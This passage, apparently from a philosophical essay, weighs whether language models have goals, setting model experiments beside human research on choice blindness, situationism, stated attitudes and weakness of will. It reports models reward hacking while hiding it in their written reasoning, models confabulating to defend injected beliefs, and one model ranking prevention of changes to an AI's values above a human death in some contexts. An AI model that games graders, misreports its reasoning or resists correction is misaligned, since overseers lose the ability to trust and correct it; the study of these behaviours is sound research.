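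For *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic planted concepts in models' internal activity and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. Even the best models detected and named the concept only about 20 per cent of the time. In another test, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's answer and asked whether the model had meant it. The model usually called the word an accident. When Lindsey also planted the concept of bread in the model's earlier activity, the model more often accepted the word as intended and made up a reason for it. This resembles choice blindness, but it suggests that the model was checking the word against its earlier internal activity as well as the text.

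Such a check can fail badly. In *Reasoning Models Confabulate to Defend Injected Beliefs About Their Own Requests*, Ou (2026) altered the internal activity of six reasoning models so that they mistook what the user had asked for. A model might receive a request for a haiku about a cellphone but behave as if the topic were quarks. When asked to quote the request, the models gave the planted topic in 47 of 48 combinations of model and topic. Four models also wrote haikus, and 95 of the 96 were about the planted topic. When Ou added a sentence naming the real topic, the models wrote only about that topic in 3 per cent of cases.

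After such warnings, one model sometimes invented a story about the user, such as that the user had asked for one topic and then corrected it to the other. These stories appeared in 8 per cent of its reasoning after a vague warning and 46 per cent after a warning that named the real topic. Ou concedes that the models might be accurately reporting a corrupted perception of the request, as someone with a faulty hearing aid might repeat the wrong word. That could explain why they misquoted the request, but it explains the invented corrections less well. The closest human parallel is the split-brain patient, who also had to make sense of something that the speaking half of the brain had no access to. The models were fairly small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and larger ones may detect more.

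### What a false explanation leaves standing

A system that invents reasons for its choices may still have a goal. The main evidence for a goal is what the system does as circumstances change. The split-brain patient was trying to find matching pictures, and he found them. Ou's models organised whole poems around the planted topic and kept to it despite warnings, even though they gave a false account of where it came from.

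A false explanation weakens self-report as evidence, including lists of wants like the one Claude gave Cappelen and Dever. This is a more serious problem for a chat model, which only talks, than for a coding agent, whose actions an observer can watch instead.

An unfaithful explanation can hide a goal. In another part of Anthropic's 2025 study, researchers trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them earn full marks for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw more than 99 per cent of the time, but in most of the tasks they mentioned it in their written reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. Their behaviour was organised very consistently around earning marks, but someone reading their reasoning would think they were trying to answer the questions correctly.

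Accepting a swapped outcome is more direct evidence that someone lacks a goal, because a person trying to get a particular thing should notice when they get something else. Most participants in the face experiment were probably not trying to get a particular photograph. People notice swaps much more often when they know and care about the options. Grassi and colleagues cite a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85 per cent of the swaps. A model that drops its choice as soon as a user disagrees probably had no goal of defending that choice, but it may still be steadily pursuing something else, such as the user's approval.

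## Conduct that changes with the situation

When people's explanations of their choices are unreliable, an observer can watch what they do instead, but conduct also varies from one setting to the next, sometimes for seemingly trivial reasons. Situationism is the view that situations explain conduct better than stable character traits such as honesty or compassion. If situationists are even partly right, the parity reply applies to conduct as well as stated preferences.

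### Four studies of honesty, helping and obedience

In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May used 33 tests of honesty, altruism and self-control on 10,865 American schoolchildren, in the classroom, at home, at play and in athletics. A child's result on one test was a poor guide to their result on another, so a child who wouldn't steal might still cheat. Croom (2014), in *Vindicating virtue*, reports that the average correlation between tests was about 0.20.

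Darley and Batson (1973), in *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, sent 40 students from Princeton Theological Seminary, one at a time, to record a short talk in another building. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, coughing and groaning. An assistant had told some students that they had a few minutes to spare, others that they should go straight over, and the rest that they were already late. In the first group, 63 per cent helped the man, compared with 45 per cent in the second and 10 per cent in the third. Some of the students were about to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller stops to help an injured stranger, and several of them stepped over the man to get past.

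In the study, 53 per cent of the students whose talk was about the parable helped, against 29 per cent of those whose talk was about careers. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study of 40 people could easily miss a real effect of that size. The study therefore doesn't prove that the topic of the talk made no difference, though people often cite it as proof. The effect of hurry also rests on small groups (the 10 per cent is one student out of ten). FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s*, which lists 64 studies and the attempts to repeat them, has no entry for this one.

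In Stanley Milgram's experiment at Yale, published in 1963, 40 men believed they were giving another man electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. All 40 went up to at least 300 volts, at which point the man pounded on the wall, and 26 went on to the maximum of 450. But in a version of the experiment where two experimenters gave contradictory orders at 150 volts, participants stopped there or one step later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016).

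Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's work in 2009, but he ended the procedure at 150 volts to protect participants. Alan Elms, who worked on the original experiments, objects in *Obedience Lite* (2016) that Burger removed much of the stress that made Milgram's findings interesting. Burger's study therefore supports Milgram's findings about obedience at lower voltages better than his best-known finding, that many participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

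The weakest of the four is Alice Isen and Paula Levin's 1972 study. They left a dime in the coin return of some public telephones in shopping malls, and a woman then dropped a folder of papers in front of each caller. Of the 16 people who had found a dime, 14 helped her, compared with one of the 25 who had not. The effect is suspiciously large for such a small sum. Their follow-up study used an apparently lost letter instead of the papers, and FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping* records that James Weyant and Russell Clark failed to replicate that follow-up in 1976. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also notes problems in replicating the original study, but adds that many other studies have found that mood affects helping.

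### What situationists concluded

The psychologist Walter Mischel started the modern argument about how consistent people's behaviour is with his 1968 book *Personality and Assessment*. Measures of personality typically correlated with behaviour at 0.3 or less, so they accounted for at most 9 per cent of the variation between people. Many readers thought Mischel was saying that people show no consistency at all, but he wrote in 1973 that they had misunderstood him.

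The philosopher Gilbert Harman wrote in 1999 that "it may even be the case that there is no such thing as character". John Doris makes a more careful claim in *Lack of Character* (2002). He calls behaviour "extraordinarily sensitive to variation in circumstance" and argues that most people lack global traits, which would show themselves across very different situations. But he accepts that people have local traits. For example, someone may be reliably honest in exams, year after year, but not about expenses.

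Doris has since restated the argument in terms of correlation size, holding that correlations of 0.3 or below are too low to establish robust traits. Romero (2025), in *Character Trouble in Times of Metascientific Trouble*, thinks that calling such a correlation small or medium doesn't show whether it matters, because its importance depends on the context. On Romero's view, Doris has a stronger argument, that traits influence conduct less than people expect and situations more. But making that argument properly would require measuring what people expect.

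People who behave this way can still have goals, and according to the best explanations of the experiments, they have several. Darley and Batson point out that the hurried students were already on their way to help the experimenter, who was relying on them. They suggest that some didn't stop because of "conflict, rather than callousness". Some of these students seemed anxious afterwards, as we would expect if they had wanted to help but had put something else first. Others apparently hadn't realized that the man might need help until an interviewer asked them about it.

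The same motive can produce opposite conduct in different situations. In a 1969 experiment, people heard a crash and a woman's cries from the next room. Of those who were alone, 70 per cent tried to help, compared with only 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who did nothing. John Sabini and Maury Silver attribute the difference to fear of embarrassment. A person who fears looking foolish has much more reason to hold back beside someone who seems to think nothing is wrong than when alone.

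### Averaging over many acts

The psychologist Seymour Epstein argued that a single act is a bad measure of a trait, much as a single exam question is a bad measure of mathematical ability. Suppose that what a child does on a test depends partly on a steady tendency and partly on things peculiar to the occasion. A correlation of 0.2 between single acts means that the tendency accounts for 20 per cent of the variation between children and the occasion for the other 80. Averaging over $k$ occasions leaves the first part alone and divides the second by $k$. If $r$ is the correlation between single acts, the correlation between two separate averages of $k$ acts is

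$$r_k = \frac{r}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. With $r = 0.2$ and $k = 25$, it gives $5/5.8$, or about 0.86. So a trait that is hard to detect in any one act can be easy to detect over many acts.

The formula gives a correlation of 0.56 for five acts. Croom reports that Hartshorne and May's correlations rose to between 0.50 and 0.60 when they combined five tests. This is encouraging but doesn't strictly test the formula, because the figure for altruism (0.61) is the correlation between the children's combined scores and their reputations among teachers and classmates, rather than a second set of tests.

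On the same assumptions, the average of 25 past acts correlates with the next single act at only $0.2/\sqrt{0.232}$, or about 0.42. We could therefore be fairly confident that one girl is more honest than another on the whole and still not know whether she will cheat on a given day. Doris can accept all of this. The calculation also assumes that the influences of different occasions are independent. If all 25 tests took place in the same classroom, averaging them would not cancel out the effects peculiar to that classroom.

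### Profiles and distributions

Epstein's method treats the effect of the situation as noise. Mischel and Yuichi Shoda thought this effect was part of a person's character. With colleagues, they recorded how aggressively children at a summer camp behaved in particular situations, such as when another child teased them or an adult warned them. One child might lash out when teased but take a warning calmly, while another might do the reverse. The two could have the same average aggression, so averaging would hide the difference.

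Mischel and Shoda describe each child by a set of rules, such as "if this situation, then that behaviour", and claim that the set stays stable even as the behaviour changes. They explain the rules by what the child believes, wants and plans. A teased child who wants to hurt the teaser behaves differently from one who wants to get away. They also define situations as the person sees them. Someone who is touchy about criticism may react to it the same way at the office and at the bowling alley, and an observer who classified situations by location would miss this pattern.

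The psychologist John Johnson complained that this theory merely puts common sense into jargon. That matters little for the question of goals, since common sense also explains conduct by what people want. A more serious problem is that anyone's conduct will fit some set of rules if each situation gets its own rule. The profile is informative only if it stays stable over time, so that how a child reacts to teasing in the first week predicts how the child reacts to it in the fourth.

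William Fleeson combined the two approaches by treating a trait as a distribution of behaviour. In a 2001 study, he had people report several times a day, for a couple of weeks, how they were acting at that moment. Nearly everyone was sometimes outgoing and sometimes withdrawn, but each person's average stayed much the same from one part of the period to another. On this view, an extravert is someone who is outgoing more often than other people are, so a quiet afternoon is not evidence against someone being an extravert.

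### Five models in five writing tasks

The nearest equivalent for language models is an experiment on deployment context, meaning the task in which a model makes a choice. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models. Each model chose between two options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, or with no stated task. It first reasoned about the choice as part of the task, then had to choose one option.

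In one half of the experiment, the models compared 15 countries in pairs on six questions. Four were subjective, such as which country has "better vibes", and two were more factual, such as which has the higher life expectancy. For every model, question and pair of contexts, the researchers tested whether the model's choices differed between the two contexts. The difference was significant in 37 per cent of the 300 tests, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. The share was 40 per cent for the subjective questions and 31 per cent for the more factual ones.

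The researchers checked whether ordinary instability could explain this by repeating the experiment on Llama-3.3-70B, this time changing the prompt's wording or the temperature instead of the context. Changing the context had made a significant difference in 22 of 60 tests. Paraphrasing the prompt did so in 3 of 30, and changing the temperature in 8 of 150, which is no more than chance. Context clearly had an effect that rewording and random sampling did not. The researchers picked this model because its choices depended on context more than those of the other open-weight models, which slightly exaggerates the contrast, but two of the others were close behind, with 21 and 20 significant results.

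These percentages show how often a difference was detectable, and with so many repetitions even a small difference could be detected. The other half of the experiment shows the size of the shifts more clearly. The models chose between pairs drawn from 50 outcomes, including deaths averted in different regions, sums of money, animals saved, a nuclear war and the model's own replacement. Trhlik and colleagues then fitted a separate set of Thurstonian utilities for each context. The rankings stayed broadly similar, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, and a typical outcome moved by two or three places. Still, about 61 per cent of the outcomes moved significantly between at least one pair of contexts, and the order was least stable among human lives and animals.

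The exchange rates between outcomes varied more. An exchange rate is the ratio of two utilities, which is supposed to show, for instance, how much money a model would treat as equal to a life. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest.

| Model | Country tests that differed, of 60 | Utility ranks that shifted (%) | Median change in exchange rates |
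|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 12.0 | 1.69× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 17.4 | 2.15× |
| Mistral Small 4 | 20 | 17.6 | 2.49× |
| Qwen3-30B | 21 | 29.4 | 2.33× |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 33.0 | 3.68× |

The figure of 2.47 probably exaggerates the effect of context, because it compares the highest and lowest of five values, which would differ even if the variation were pure noise. Between two contexts taken at random, the typical factor was 1.55. A ratio also becomes very large when the utility in the denominator is close to zero, which may be why Mistral's rates changed by a factor of more than 155 for one pair in twenty. The controls for paraphrase and temperature covered only the countries, so nobody knows how much a simple rewording would have changed the exchange rates.

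Some of the shifts would matter if a model acted on them. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing a death in six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script and for none in the other three contexts.

### Whether the replies about people work for models

Models do seem to have conditional profiles. The differences between contexts persisted over many repetitions and followed a pattern. Compared with their own averages, all five models favoured poorer countries (the "Global South") more when writing a vlog, and richer ones more when they had no stated task. But Mischel and Shoda's profiles were supposed to distinguish one child from another. A shift shared by all five models is more like the effect of being late, which made seminarians in general less helpful. There are also some signs of individual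 profiles. For example, Claude ranked debts unusually high in Reddit posts.

It is less clear that these profiles are stable in the way the children's were. Trhlik and colleagues describe their results as a snapshot. To test this, someone would need to work out a model's profile from half of the countries and use it to predict the other half, or ask the same model again a month later with new wording.

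Averaging across contexts also makes models' rankings more consistent, up to a point. Among the outcomes that concern human life, the average correlation between contexts was 0.88. If we treat the five contexts as a fair sample of writing tasks, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a correlation of about 0.97 between averages over these five and averages over another five. These figures don't show that models are more consistent than Hartshorne and May's children, whose correlation was 0.20, because the children's figure compares single acts, while each model's ranking in each context already summarises thousands of choices.

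Researchers have to average across contexts, though. Asking the same question a thousand times with no stated task measures one context very precisely, as 25 tests in one classroom would. Earlier work on models' preferences mostly did this, and when models were asked about countries, the result with no stated task fell near one end of the range across contexts.

Fleeson's approach suggests reporting a model's average leaning together with its spread. The averages showed real differences, with Claude, Qwen and Mistral leaning towards the Global South on the subjective questions. For people, it is fairly clear which situations to average over, because people encounter them in certain proportions in their lives, but a model's mix of situations depends on who is using it. The same Claude model might write only news summaries for one company and only forum posts for another, so no single average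 would suit both.

### Writing in someone else's voice

A speechwriter who praises farm subsidies for one client and attacks them for another has not changed her mind. The models may have been doing something similar. Trhlik and colleagues chose writing tasks partly because these tasks don't tell a model whom to play, as an instruction to adopt a persona would. But the user is meant to read a vlog script aloud, and the researchers acknowledge that writing one requires the model to speak as the user. A Reddit post is also usually written in a person's voice.

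They leave open whether context changes a model's preferences or only its guess about what the user expects, and say that their conclusions hold either way. That is right for someone checking a model before release, but the distinction matters a great deal when judging whether the model has goals. If only the guess changes, the model may have a single aim throughout, such as pleasing the user, which is one of the two possibilities that Goldstein and Levinstein raised. Sabini and Silver gave the same kind of explanation for the bystanders' behavior.

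Claude's answers about which country's people live longer differed significantly between six of the ten pairs of contexts, which suggests that voice doesn't fully explain the variation. A ghostwriter has no obvious reason to change such a fact, though she might do so to imitate a client who gets facts wrong. A casual writing task might also make the model reason less carefully.

An experiment could separate these explanations by stating the user's opinion and keeping it the same in all five contexts. If the differences then mostly disappeared, the models had probably been guessing what users wanted. Researchers could also let the model spend a small budget after it finished writing, having told it that no reader would see how it spent the money. If the model had stable goals of its own, its spending should be similar across contexts, just as a speechwriter's own donations don't depend on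 whose speech she has just written.

### Goals that hold only in some contexts

If the differences remain, and a model favours one outcome in news articles and another in forum posts, it can still have a goal within each task, like the assistant with its two charities, provided that it keeps working towards the same outcome when a source turns out to be wrong or an editor wants the piece shorter. Doris's local traits are real for the same reason, so an accountant who cheats at cards can still be scrupulous at work.

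A context-bound goal helps us predict behaviour only within its context. After reading a thousand of a model's news articles, we might predict the next thousand quite well and still have no idea what it would favour in a forum post. This is why Trhlik and colleagues warn that a safety test in one context gives limited assurance about another. The observer also has to work out where the context ends. An accountant's colleagues know roughly what counts as work, because they share her idea of it. It is much harder to say whether a model would treat a newspaper's blog as a news article or as something closer to a Reddit post, and at present we can only find out by testing it.

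Within the same model, some preferences also hold across more contexts than others. World events such as a nuclear war or a cure for Alzheimer's kept nearly the same rank in every context, but the ranking of human lives in different regions changed. So the claim that a model's values depend on the task is true of only some of its values.

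## Whether a stated preference motivates effort

A model could rank outcomes the same way in every context and still do nothing about them, but we expect a desire to motivate some effort. Someone who says Bergman's films are better than the Bond series but never chooses to watch one has an opinion about them but no wish to see them. If she drove an hour through the rain to a Bergman screening, we would say she wanted to see it. Even ten-month-olds seem to judge how much a cartoon agent wants something by how high a barrier it will jump to get it.

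The rankings that researchers fit to a model's choices might be perfectly coherent and still not motivate any effort. Critics can therefore object to the claim that models have goals without mentioning inconsistency.

### Rewards that models had ranked high or low

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman tested whether stated preferences motivate effort in seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. They first had each model choose between outcomes of four kinds: saving people of different religions, saving people from different countries, saving animals, and enacting political policies. The rankings fitted to these choices predicted 94.4 per cent of new choices and almost always put saving more members of a group above saving fewer.

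The models then wrote persuasive essays, reports on technical failures and abstracts for grant proposals, and translated Chinese passages into English. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's own ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other models judged 8,400 pairs of entries without seeing the rewards.

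Entries written for a high-ranked reward won 51.2 per cent of the time, close to chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable advantage. These figures leave out ties, which made up 54 per cent of the pairs. The table shows this result beside Zhou and Ackerman's other comparisons.

| First entry against second entry | Wins for the first (%) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
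| High-ranked reward against low-ranked reward | 51.2 | 48.7–53.6 |
| High-ranked reward against funding for a children's hospital | 48.6 | 45.7–51.4 |
| Plea for maximum effort against no plea | 76.8 | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2 | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5 | 35.7–45.3 |

The judges rated essays higher when the models had been urged to try harder, so the models could write better and the judges could tell. The reward may still have a small effect, but even the top of the interval is only 3.6 points above chance, less than a seventh of the 26.8 points for the plea for effort. Letting the models reason before they wrote essays made no difference. On a set of coding problems, they solved 57.7 per cent for a high-ranked reward, 59.5 per cent for a low-ranked one and 57.3 per cent for none. The coding result is weak evidence, though,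 because urging the models to try harder did not improve their coding either.

Zhou and Ackerman conclude that these methods do not find "desires" of the kind that move people and animals, and that rankings that look misaligned are therefore not necessarily a safety concern. They did not test the most capable models, because of the cost.

### Why the rewards may have failed

No sponsor existed, and the models may have realised this. A person who suspects a prize is fictitious has no reason to work harder for it. But the harmful causes, such as research into biological weapons, appeared in the same kind of prompt and made the writing worse, so the stated cause must have affected the models. This doesn't show that they believed in it, because developers train models to hold back from anything connected with such weapons, and that habit could affect the writing even if a model treated the competition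 as fictional.

The harm result also complicates the claim that preferences don't motivate models. The researchers chose the harmful causes and never had the models rank them, but the models would probably have put them near the bottom. If so, the models did worse work for causes they would have ranked low. Most of the low-ranked rewards in the main experiment were mildly good by comparison, such as saving a single cockroach. The exception was policies, where the lowest-ranked outcomes included a nationwide ban on abortion and wider use of the death penalty.

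Zhou and Ackerman sorted the pairs by how far apart the two rewards ranked, and the tenth with the widest gaps had the highest win rate, at 57.3 per cent. They attribute this to worse writing for low-ranked policies. This is one group of ten, and the overall trend was not significant, but it suggests that models may put less effort into causes they object to without putting more into causes they favour. Some people are like this too. An accountant who would refuse to work for an arms dealer may do no better work for a children's charity than for a furniture shop.

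Indifference to the reward may even be a sign that a model has a different goal, such as doing the assigned task well. We would think less of a translator whose work got worse whenever she cared less about who would benefit. Training reinforces good answers on any subject, so a model whose main goal is to do the task well should write equally well whether the reward benefits pandas or cockroaches.

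This explanation has to account for why the plea improved the work of models that were supposedly already doing the task well. Perhaps the models took the plea as a further instruction about what to write. It made their failure reports about 66 words longer and their vocabulary rarer, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. A model may treat "produce the strongest essay you can" as part of the task and the sponsor's plans as background. If so, the plea's effect shows that instructions can change the quality of the writing, but not what would motivate a model.

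### Advice, refusals and accuracy

A model's preferences can influence its advice to users without making it try harder. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) measured how five unnamed models ranked 72 potential recipients of donations. In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two recipients to give it to. The ranking implied by each model's advice correlated with its original ranking at 0.94 to 0.98.

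The match between the models' stated preferences and their donation recommendations is not very impressive, because the two questions were nearly the same. The researchers had measured preferences by asking which entity "has the most positive impact on the world", and anyone who answers that question will probably recommend the same entity for a donation. The models' refusals are more interesting, because nothing in the prompt asked them to act on a preference. All five models refused to give donation advice more often when it involved entities they ranked low, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.83.

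The models' performance depended much less on their rankings. In one test, the user would win $1,000 for a named entity if the model answered a reading question correctly. Two models were more accurate when the money would go to an entity they preferred, one was less accurate, and two showed no reliable difference. The model with the clearest effect answered 88.9 per cent of questions correctly for its least preferred entities and 89.5 per cent for its most preferred, a difference of about 64 correct answers out of 9,427. Slama and colleagues found no effect on longer tasks that required tools, but they compared only ten entities per model and could have missed a small effect.

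They suggest that training to be helpful may suppress the influence of preferences on performance, or that the preferences may be shallow associations learned from text. Either explanation would fit Zhou and Ackerman's result. But a ranking that doesn't motivate better essays may still do harm, because a model that steers thousands of donors away from an organisation affects where money goes, however little effort that takes.

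*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used preferences fitted to models' answers to predict the outcomes of the last round of several games, when the models had no later moves to plan for. The predictions were most consistently wrong about the model's own monetary payoff. Perhaps models have learned how people talk about money without having any use for it themselves.

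Gu, Wang and Han (2025) report a gap between stated and revealed preferences in *Alignment Revisited*, but they did not measure effort. They asked models 23 general questions and then had them choose between two options in specific scenarios. On average, the share of answers favouring a given principle shifted by 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Some of these shifts look like real failures to follow a stated principle, as when a model says that language models should avoid gender stereotypes and then has to choose "she" or "he" for a nurse. In other cases, a model could change its answer without contradicting itself, because the general question and the scenario differed. One general question was whether *people* put looks before money when choosing a partner, but the model then had to choose a partner while playing a man called Peter. Another asked whether it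 is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, but one of the scenarios involved sacrificing two.

### What people say and what they do

People's statements are also an unreliable guide to their behaviour. In the early 1930s, the sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one refused to serve them. Six months later, he wrote to ask whether these places would accept "members of the Chinese race" as guests. Of the 128 that replied, 118 said no.

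The person who answered the letter may not have been the person at the desk, and it is easier to turn away an imaginary guest than a polite couple in the lobby. *Attitudes versus actions* (Dockery and Bedeian, 1989) argues that psychologists have misread LaPiere's study. It says the gap was between what a questionnaire measures and people's true attitudes, which are tendencies to act. The same could be true of models. A fitted ranking may fail to predict effort because it poorly measures what the model is disposed to do, rather than because the model has a desire that fails to move it.

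In 1969, the psychologist Allan Wicker reviewed dozens of studies and found that correlations between attitudes and behaviour were rarely above 0.3 and often close to zero. Stephen Kraus's 1995 meta-analysis of 88 studies found a higher average correlation of 0.38. But a correlation doesn't show that the attitude caused the behaviour. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran addressed this in 2006 by collecting 47 experiments that had changed people's intentions. On average, intentions changed by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. So intentions do affect behaviour, though behaviour changed only a little over half as much as intentions did.

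Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, compared stated intentions with behaviour in 11 models. For example, they asked whether a model intended to turn over cards carefully in a gambling game, and then had it play. When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 across three tasks, close to the 0.47 or so found in research on people. When they were in separate conversations, only two of the 11 models showed a reliably positive correlation. The second result is the fairer comparison with people, because researchers often measure people's behaviour days or weeks after asking about their intentions, when participants no longer have the questionnaire in front of them.

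Questions about general personality predict behaviour less well. *The Personality Illusion* reports that models' descriptions of their own traits did not reliably predict their behaviour, and that giving a model a persona changed its descriptions much more than its behaviour. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Does Not Predict LLM Behavior*, Contreras (2026) tested 25 models with a questionnaire based on things that language models do and got a similar result, so the use of questionnaires designed for humans is probably not the only problem.

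These correlations can't show whether people try harder than models for what they prefer. Kraus's figure is a correlation across people, while Slama and colleagues' figures are correlations across organisations as ranked by one model. A correlation can also be high when the effect is tiny. The correlation between preference and accuracy was 0.64 for the model whose accuracy rose by less than one percentage point.

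### Pressing keys for the Red Cross

The closest human counterpart to the writing competition is an experiment in which people could work for a charity. DellaVigna and Pope (2017), in *What Motivates Effort?*, had 9,861 online workers alternately press the "a" and "b" keys for ten minutes, which is dull and tiring. Everyone received $1, and the researchers varied what else depended on the score. In their model, a worker chooses the number of points $e$ that maximises

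$$(s + p)\,e - c(e)$$

where $s$ is the worker's motivation without extra pay, $p$ is the reward per point and $c(e)$ is the cost of the effort. The worker stops when one more point would cost more than $s + p$.

Paying workers one cent per 100 points raised their scores by 33 per cent. Asking them to "try as hard as you can" and two kinds of comparison with other workers each raised scores by 15 to 21 per cent. When the one cent per 100 points went to the Red Cross instead, scores rose by about a quarter, from roughly 1,520 points to 1,910. With a ten-cent donation per 100 points, scores were practically the same, at about 1,920.

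Nearly all these workers would presumably say that ten cents for the Red Cross is better than one. Yet those who earned it ten cents did no more work than those who earned it one, although many of the 208 experts who forecast the results expected them to do more. DellaVigna and Pope attribute this to "warm glow", meaning that people enjoy helping but give little thought to how much their help achieves. Each worker saw only one rate, just as each model saw only one reward when it wrote an entry.

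To compare the sizes roughly, we can convert both experiments to standard deviations. If the quality of writing follows a bell curve, a win rate $w$ corresponds to a difference of

$$d = \sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(w)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ turns a probability back into a distance on the curve. The models' 51.2 per cent becomes 0.04, and the 76.8 per cent for the plea becomes about 1.0. Both are probably too high, because they leave out the ties. Using the spread of 740 points from DellaVigna and Pope's pilot, raising the Red Cross's rate from one cent to ten made a difference of about 0.01 for people, a plea made a difference of 0.3, and having any donation at all made a difference of 0.5.

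So people responded no more than models did to the better of two good causes. People did work harder for a charity than for nothing, whereas the models wrote no better for the prospect of saving 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. The plea worked less well on people than the charity did, but far better on models than any cause did. However, the donations in the human experiment were real, and nobody has run the writing competition on people with an imaginary sponsor.

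The formula also suggests why effort is hard to measure in a model. A worker's fingers get tired, but it isn't clear what extra effort a model makes to write a better essay if it doesn't reason first. An agent with a limited number of steps would be easier to study, because researchers could give it two jobs that benefit different causes and see how it divides its steps between them.

### A stronger objection to particular goals

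For the outcomes in these rankings, this is a stronger objection than inconsistency. A model whose answers vary may still be working towards something, but a ranking that affects only a model's answers is not a goal, however coherent. The parity reply doesn't answer this objection, because we apply the same standard to people. A man who puts ending malaria at the top of every list but never gives money or time to it does not have the goal of ending malaria.

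He may have plenty of other goals, though. Most people could rank thousands of outcomes they will never pursue, and sometimes they don't pursue even the ones they judge best. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment is therefore good evidence that the seven models they tested were not trying to save giant pandas, but weak evidence about whether the models were trying to write a good essay. The models' response to the plea is some evidence that they were trying to do what the user asked.

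## Weakness of will and preferences that reverse with time

People sometimes act against a goal they are working towards, as Dana does when she smokes in the evening despite her nicotine patches. Philosophers call this akrasia, which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. The encyclopedia entry *Weakness of the Will* explains that the Greek word means a lack of power, here the power to control oneself. For Aristotle, an akratic person is worse than most people at resisting temptation, and a self-controlled person is better.

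### The puzzle of acting against one's judgement

Socrates denies in Plato's *Protagoras* that akrasia ever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will*, he holds that nobody who knows or believes that a better course is open will carry on with a worse one. If so, Dana must think smoking is best when she lights up. Three claims, simplified from Davidson, show why someone might believe this:

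1. If someone judges A better than B, she wants A more than B.
2. If she wants A more than B and believes she is free to do either, she will do A if she intentionally does either.
3. People sometimes intentionally do B while judging A better.

Each claim is plausible, but together they look inconsistent. Davidson argued in 1970 that all three are true, because "judging" covers two different things. Dana judges that *given all her reasons*, not smoking is better. She also judges, without that condition, that smoking now is better, and she acts on this second judgement. The two don't contradict each other, just as "given those clouds, rain is likely" doesn't contradict "it will stay dry". She is still irrational, because she breaks what Davidson calls the principle of continence, which requires people to act on the judgement based on all their reasons.

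Sergio Tenenbaum reports that many philosophers reject this solution because they doubt that a weak-willed person makes the second judgement at all. Dana may light up while thinking, without reservation, that she is doing the worse thing. That seems realistic, and it means that people's actions don't always show what they judge best.

Richard Holton thinks weakness of will is a different failing, that of giving up a resolution too easily. He draws on Michael Bratman's idea that an intention resists reconsideration. Suppose Dana resolves on Monday not to smoke all week, and on Tuesday persuades herself that one cigarette is fine. She is weak-willed in Holton's sense but not akratic, since she acts on her new judgement. Someone can also be strong-willed in acting against her best judgement, which Yao (2017) discusses in *Strong-willed Akrasia*. An example might be a person who keeps a vow of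 revenge that she thinks she should drop.

*Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will* replies that akrasia is the central case of weakness of will, and that Holton describes a failed attempt to deal with it. Ordinary usage doesn't settle the matter. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and May ran experiments on how people use the phrase and concluded that it fits neither account exactly.

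### Why a preference can reverse as a reward comes near

Dana may not be acting against her judgement if her preferences simply change between morning and evening. Psychologists often describe such changes with hyperbolic discounting, in which the present value $V$ of a reward $A$ after a delay $D$ is

$$V = \frac{A}{1 + kD}$$

The number $k$ sets how steeply value falls with delay. Suppose it is 0.25 per day, and someone can have 50 now or 100 in six days. The 100 is worth only $100/(1 + 0.25 \times 6) = 40$ to her now, so she takes the 50. If we add ten days to both delays, she prefers the 100.

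| Days until the smaller reward | Value of 50 | Value of 100, six days later |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.3 | 20.0 |
| 2 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| 0 | 50.0 | 40.0 |

Ten days ahead, she plans to wait for the larger reward. Once the smaller one is less than two days away, she prefers it, although only the date has changed.

Exponential discounting never produces such a reversal. On that theory, each day of delay multiplies value by the same factor $\delta$, so $V = A\delta^{D}$. If the smaller reward is $d$ days away, the ratio of the two values is

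$$\frac{100\,\delta^{\,d+6}}{50\,\delta^{\,d}} = 2\delta^{6}$$

The $d$ cancels, so the ratio is the same at every distance. With $\delta = 0.9$ it is about 1.06, so the person always waits. With $\delta = 0.85$ it is about 0.75, so she is very impatient and always takes the 50, but she never changes her mind.

Economists often use a simpler variant called quasi-hyperbolic discounting, which adds a penalty for anything that isn't immediate:

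$$U = u_0 + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta^{t} u_t$$

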